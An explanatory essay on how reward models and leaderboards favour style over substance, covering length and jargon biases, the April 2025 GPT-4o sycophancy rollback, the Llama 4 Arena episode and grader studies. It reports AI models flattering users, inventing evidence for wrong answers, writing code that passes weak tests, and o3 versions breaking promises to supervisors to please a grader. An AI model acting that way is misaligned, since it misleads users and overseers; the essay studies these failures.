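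- For general questions, the reward model could then predict only 52.6% of people's choices, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing.
- For the conversations, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62.
- For technical questions, the chatbot's answers became shorter than before training, at 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary chatbot's answers 57% of the time.

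The technical result shows that a reward model can learn something other than length from suitable data. But a length correction, like style control, penalises useful detail along with padding. It also does not correct for bold text, jargon or praise.

These experiments used small models from 2023, so their percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The choice of judge is still a problem, because *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. If a remedy raises a chatbot's win rate with such a judge, the developer still doesn't know whether the answers have more substance.

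### Jargon, vagueness and praise

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to make the feature much stronger. They then had it rewrite each answer again without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

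The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than random guessing. Across all five features, reward models and AI judges together disagreed with people 39.4% of the time.

Lists were an exception. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. If the 89.5% is the reward models' average, people must also have chosen the list at least about three quarters of the time. This is stronger evidence that people like formatting than the 57% from Soumik's two readers, although rewriting prose as a list may also slightly change the content.

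Some of these biases probably come from the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, about the same slight lean as in the two-feature example. On the rewritten pairs, a reward model tended to score answers higher when the features were stronger (average correlation 0.36), but people chose those answers slightly less often (−0.12). People may have liked some jargon in the original data because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it, but disliked jargon that added no knowledge.

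The proposed remedy is to add such pairs to the training data and mark the exaggerated version as the loser. This lowered the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also halved the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, without lowering the models' overall score on a standard test. The method works only for features that a developer thinks to test, and always marking the response with a list as the loser would teach a reward model to ignore something that readers like.

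### More approval without more correct answers

Padding and jargon are easy to see, but training could also make errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks, so they could compare people's approval with correctness.

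The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

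| | Questions, reward from arena votes | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

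Correctness barely improved. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen progress in all three cases.

The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540) but made more mistakes.

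However, the training had faults that may explain much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Training could therefore reward persuasive answers but had almost no way to reward correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

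They then repeated the training with reward from arena votes, but gave the full passages to a newer Llama model and to the reward model, and let the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the gain.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained only one of the three models. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short. But in another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, the original researchers say that shortening inputs is common in training software,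 and that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training, but the critique narrows what this result shows. The experiment is evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. Wen and colleagues have some evidence on that question. When they trained with true correctness as the reward, the answers became more accurate, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

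### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to the company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for telling users what they want to hear.)

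OpenAI had made several changes at once to how it used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

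Before the launch, three kinds of check gave different impressions:

- Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good. None of the tests that decide a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs, choices between two answers and how much people use the product.
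- Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update, which had good metrics, despite a few testers' negative impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce its flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

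OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who enjoys hearing that their business idea is brilliant may press thumbs-up and find out months later that the idea was bad, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. Hiding the model's name wouldn't help, because the flattery is in the answer.

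User feedback favoured flattery, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment were about equally likely to choose the flattering and the neutral version. This may be because they were reading praise for someone else's opinion, whereas ChatGPT users receive the praise themselves. If so, a reward model trained on paid raters' choices could be less prone to flattery than one trained on users' reactions.

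OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test or the weight of the new reward, and calls its explanation an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't prove that thumbs-up data caused the flattery. It is stronger evidence that user tests can miss a serious problem, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days despite positive results from users.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try new versions early. But it is hard to base a launch rule on expert testers' impressions. Testers will often feel a new version is slightly off just because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI doesn't report how often such warnings turned out to be wrong.

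Rising user standards also weaken a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs-up may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

### Two versions of Llama 4

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the site, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, but Meta released a different version to the public.

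Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that Arena's operators said style and tone had been an important factor in the votes. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could read the answers. They also added the public version to the site and promised to change their rules. In the statement Willison quoted, they said that Meta's reading of the existing policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

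Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting alone probably don't explain its high rank. Tone, humour and emoji could explain the rest, or the content could be better. Benchmark results for both versions would help separate these explanations. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the public version as 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's index at the time. That index covers a different set of models and measures capability instead of appeal, so it can't show where voters would have ranked the public version.

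People liked the experimental version's answers, and their votes may have been sincere. The ranking was misleading because someone who saw Maverick in second place and downloaded it got a different model from the one people had voted for.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

A developer can also use votes to select a model without training a reward model. It can submit many versions to an arena under codenames and release the one voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had tested ten between January and March. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the site.

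Picking the highest score from many versions gives an inflated result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is partly the luckiest. In symbols, if a developer tests N versions and R̂ is each version's estimated rating:

average of max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N) > average of a single R̂

The size of this effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. LMArena calculates that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes arrive.

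A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the part that comes from luck. A rating based on 3,000 decisive votes against equally good opponents has a typical error of about 6 points. On average, the highest-scoring of 50 identical models will be rated about 2.25 times that error, or about 14 points, above its true rating. The effect is larger with fewer votes. For 27 identical versions with 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points, enough to reorder closely ranked models.

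Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the two scores don't differ meaningfully. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish only the better score would gain from this kind of random difference. In another test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Those margins overlap too, so part of the 38-point gap may be luck.

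New votes correct for luck but not for a real difference in appeal. Suppose the 27 versions are equally capable, but differences in tone give their true ratings a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular version would then be about 40 points above the average, and new votes would confirm its lead. LMArena says that any substantial boost must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if the best model is the one that voters prefer, but that version may be no more capable than the others.

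Singh and colleagues raised a second concern about unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of arena data. Increasing the share of arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited, which suggests that the model had adapted to the arena more than it had improved in general.

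LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It also disputed the claim of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Willison was disappointed that the site's first, shorter reply did not address developers choosing the best of many scores.

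Arena's rules from April 2026 address some of these problems. Developers can still test several private versions and withdraw them, but a score from before the release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the luck. If a developer offers early public access on the site, it must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. That rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. The rules don't stop developers from choosing the version with the most appealing style, and it is hard to see how a site that ranks models by preference could.

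### Rewards that don't depend on taste

When a task has a checkable answer, a developer can score the answer by checking it instead of using a reward model. A mathematics answer can earn 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a program can earn a point for passing its tests. In the two-feature example, this sets the weight on length to zero, so the chatbot gains nothing from extra words unless they help it reach the right answer.

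The check has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues based their programming reward on tests rather than taste, but they used only the two simplest tests. Training produced programs that passed simple tests, and people who checked the programs with simple tests of their own approved them. More thorough tests would catch more of the errors in these programs, but someone has to write those tests.

A model can also learn to satisfy the grader, the process that scores its answers, instead of serving the purpose behind the grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, none of which had gone through safety training. It examined whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or whatever it expected the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically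 as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it could succeed only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

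| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely. Just reading about honesty may have made every copy more honest, but that should affect both columns, so it can't easily explain the growing difference. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the researchers varied harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks. The models again tended to follow the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

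Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These results come from unfinished models, so they don't show how often released chatbots behave this way, but they do matter for the choice of remedy. The usual remedy for a model that learns the wrong lesson from training is to add tasks where that lesson leads to a low score. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may fail here because a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards will score well on the added tasks too, which leaves the training nothing to correct. If the grader is a person, or a reward model that imitates one, such a model would aim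 for whatever looks right to that person.

Checkable rewards also cover only part of what people ask chatbots to do. A program can confirm that the sums in a loan comparison are right, but not that the explanation is clear or that the advice suits the person who asked. An answer to a question about a breakup may contain nothing a program can check. Developers who train on mathematics and code still have to rely on somebody's judgment to reward the qualities a program can't check.

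Using expert raters is one way to improve that judgment, since they catch more serious errors than a crowd does, but they are slow. The professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study spent more than an hour on each comparison. At that pace, ten people would need a full working year to judge about 19,600 pairs, the number Singhal and colleagues used for general questions. A reward model trained on the professionals' choices would probably penalise wrong figures more than one trained on arena votes. But the professionals also gave credit for layout, so the model could still learn to score attractive slides too highly.
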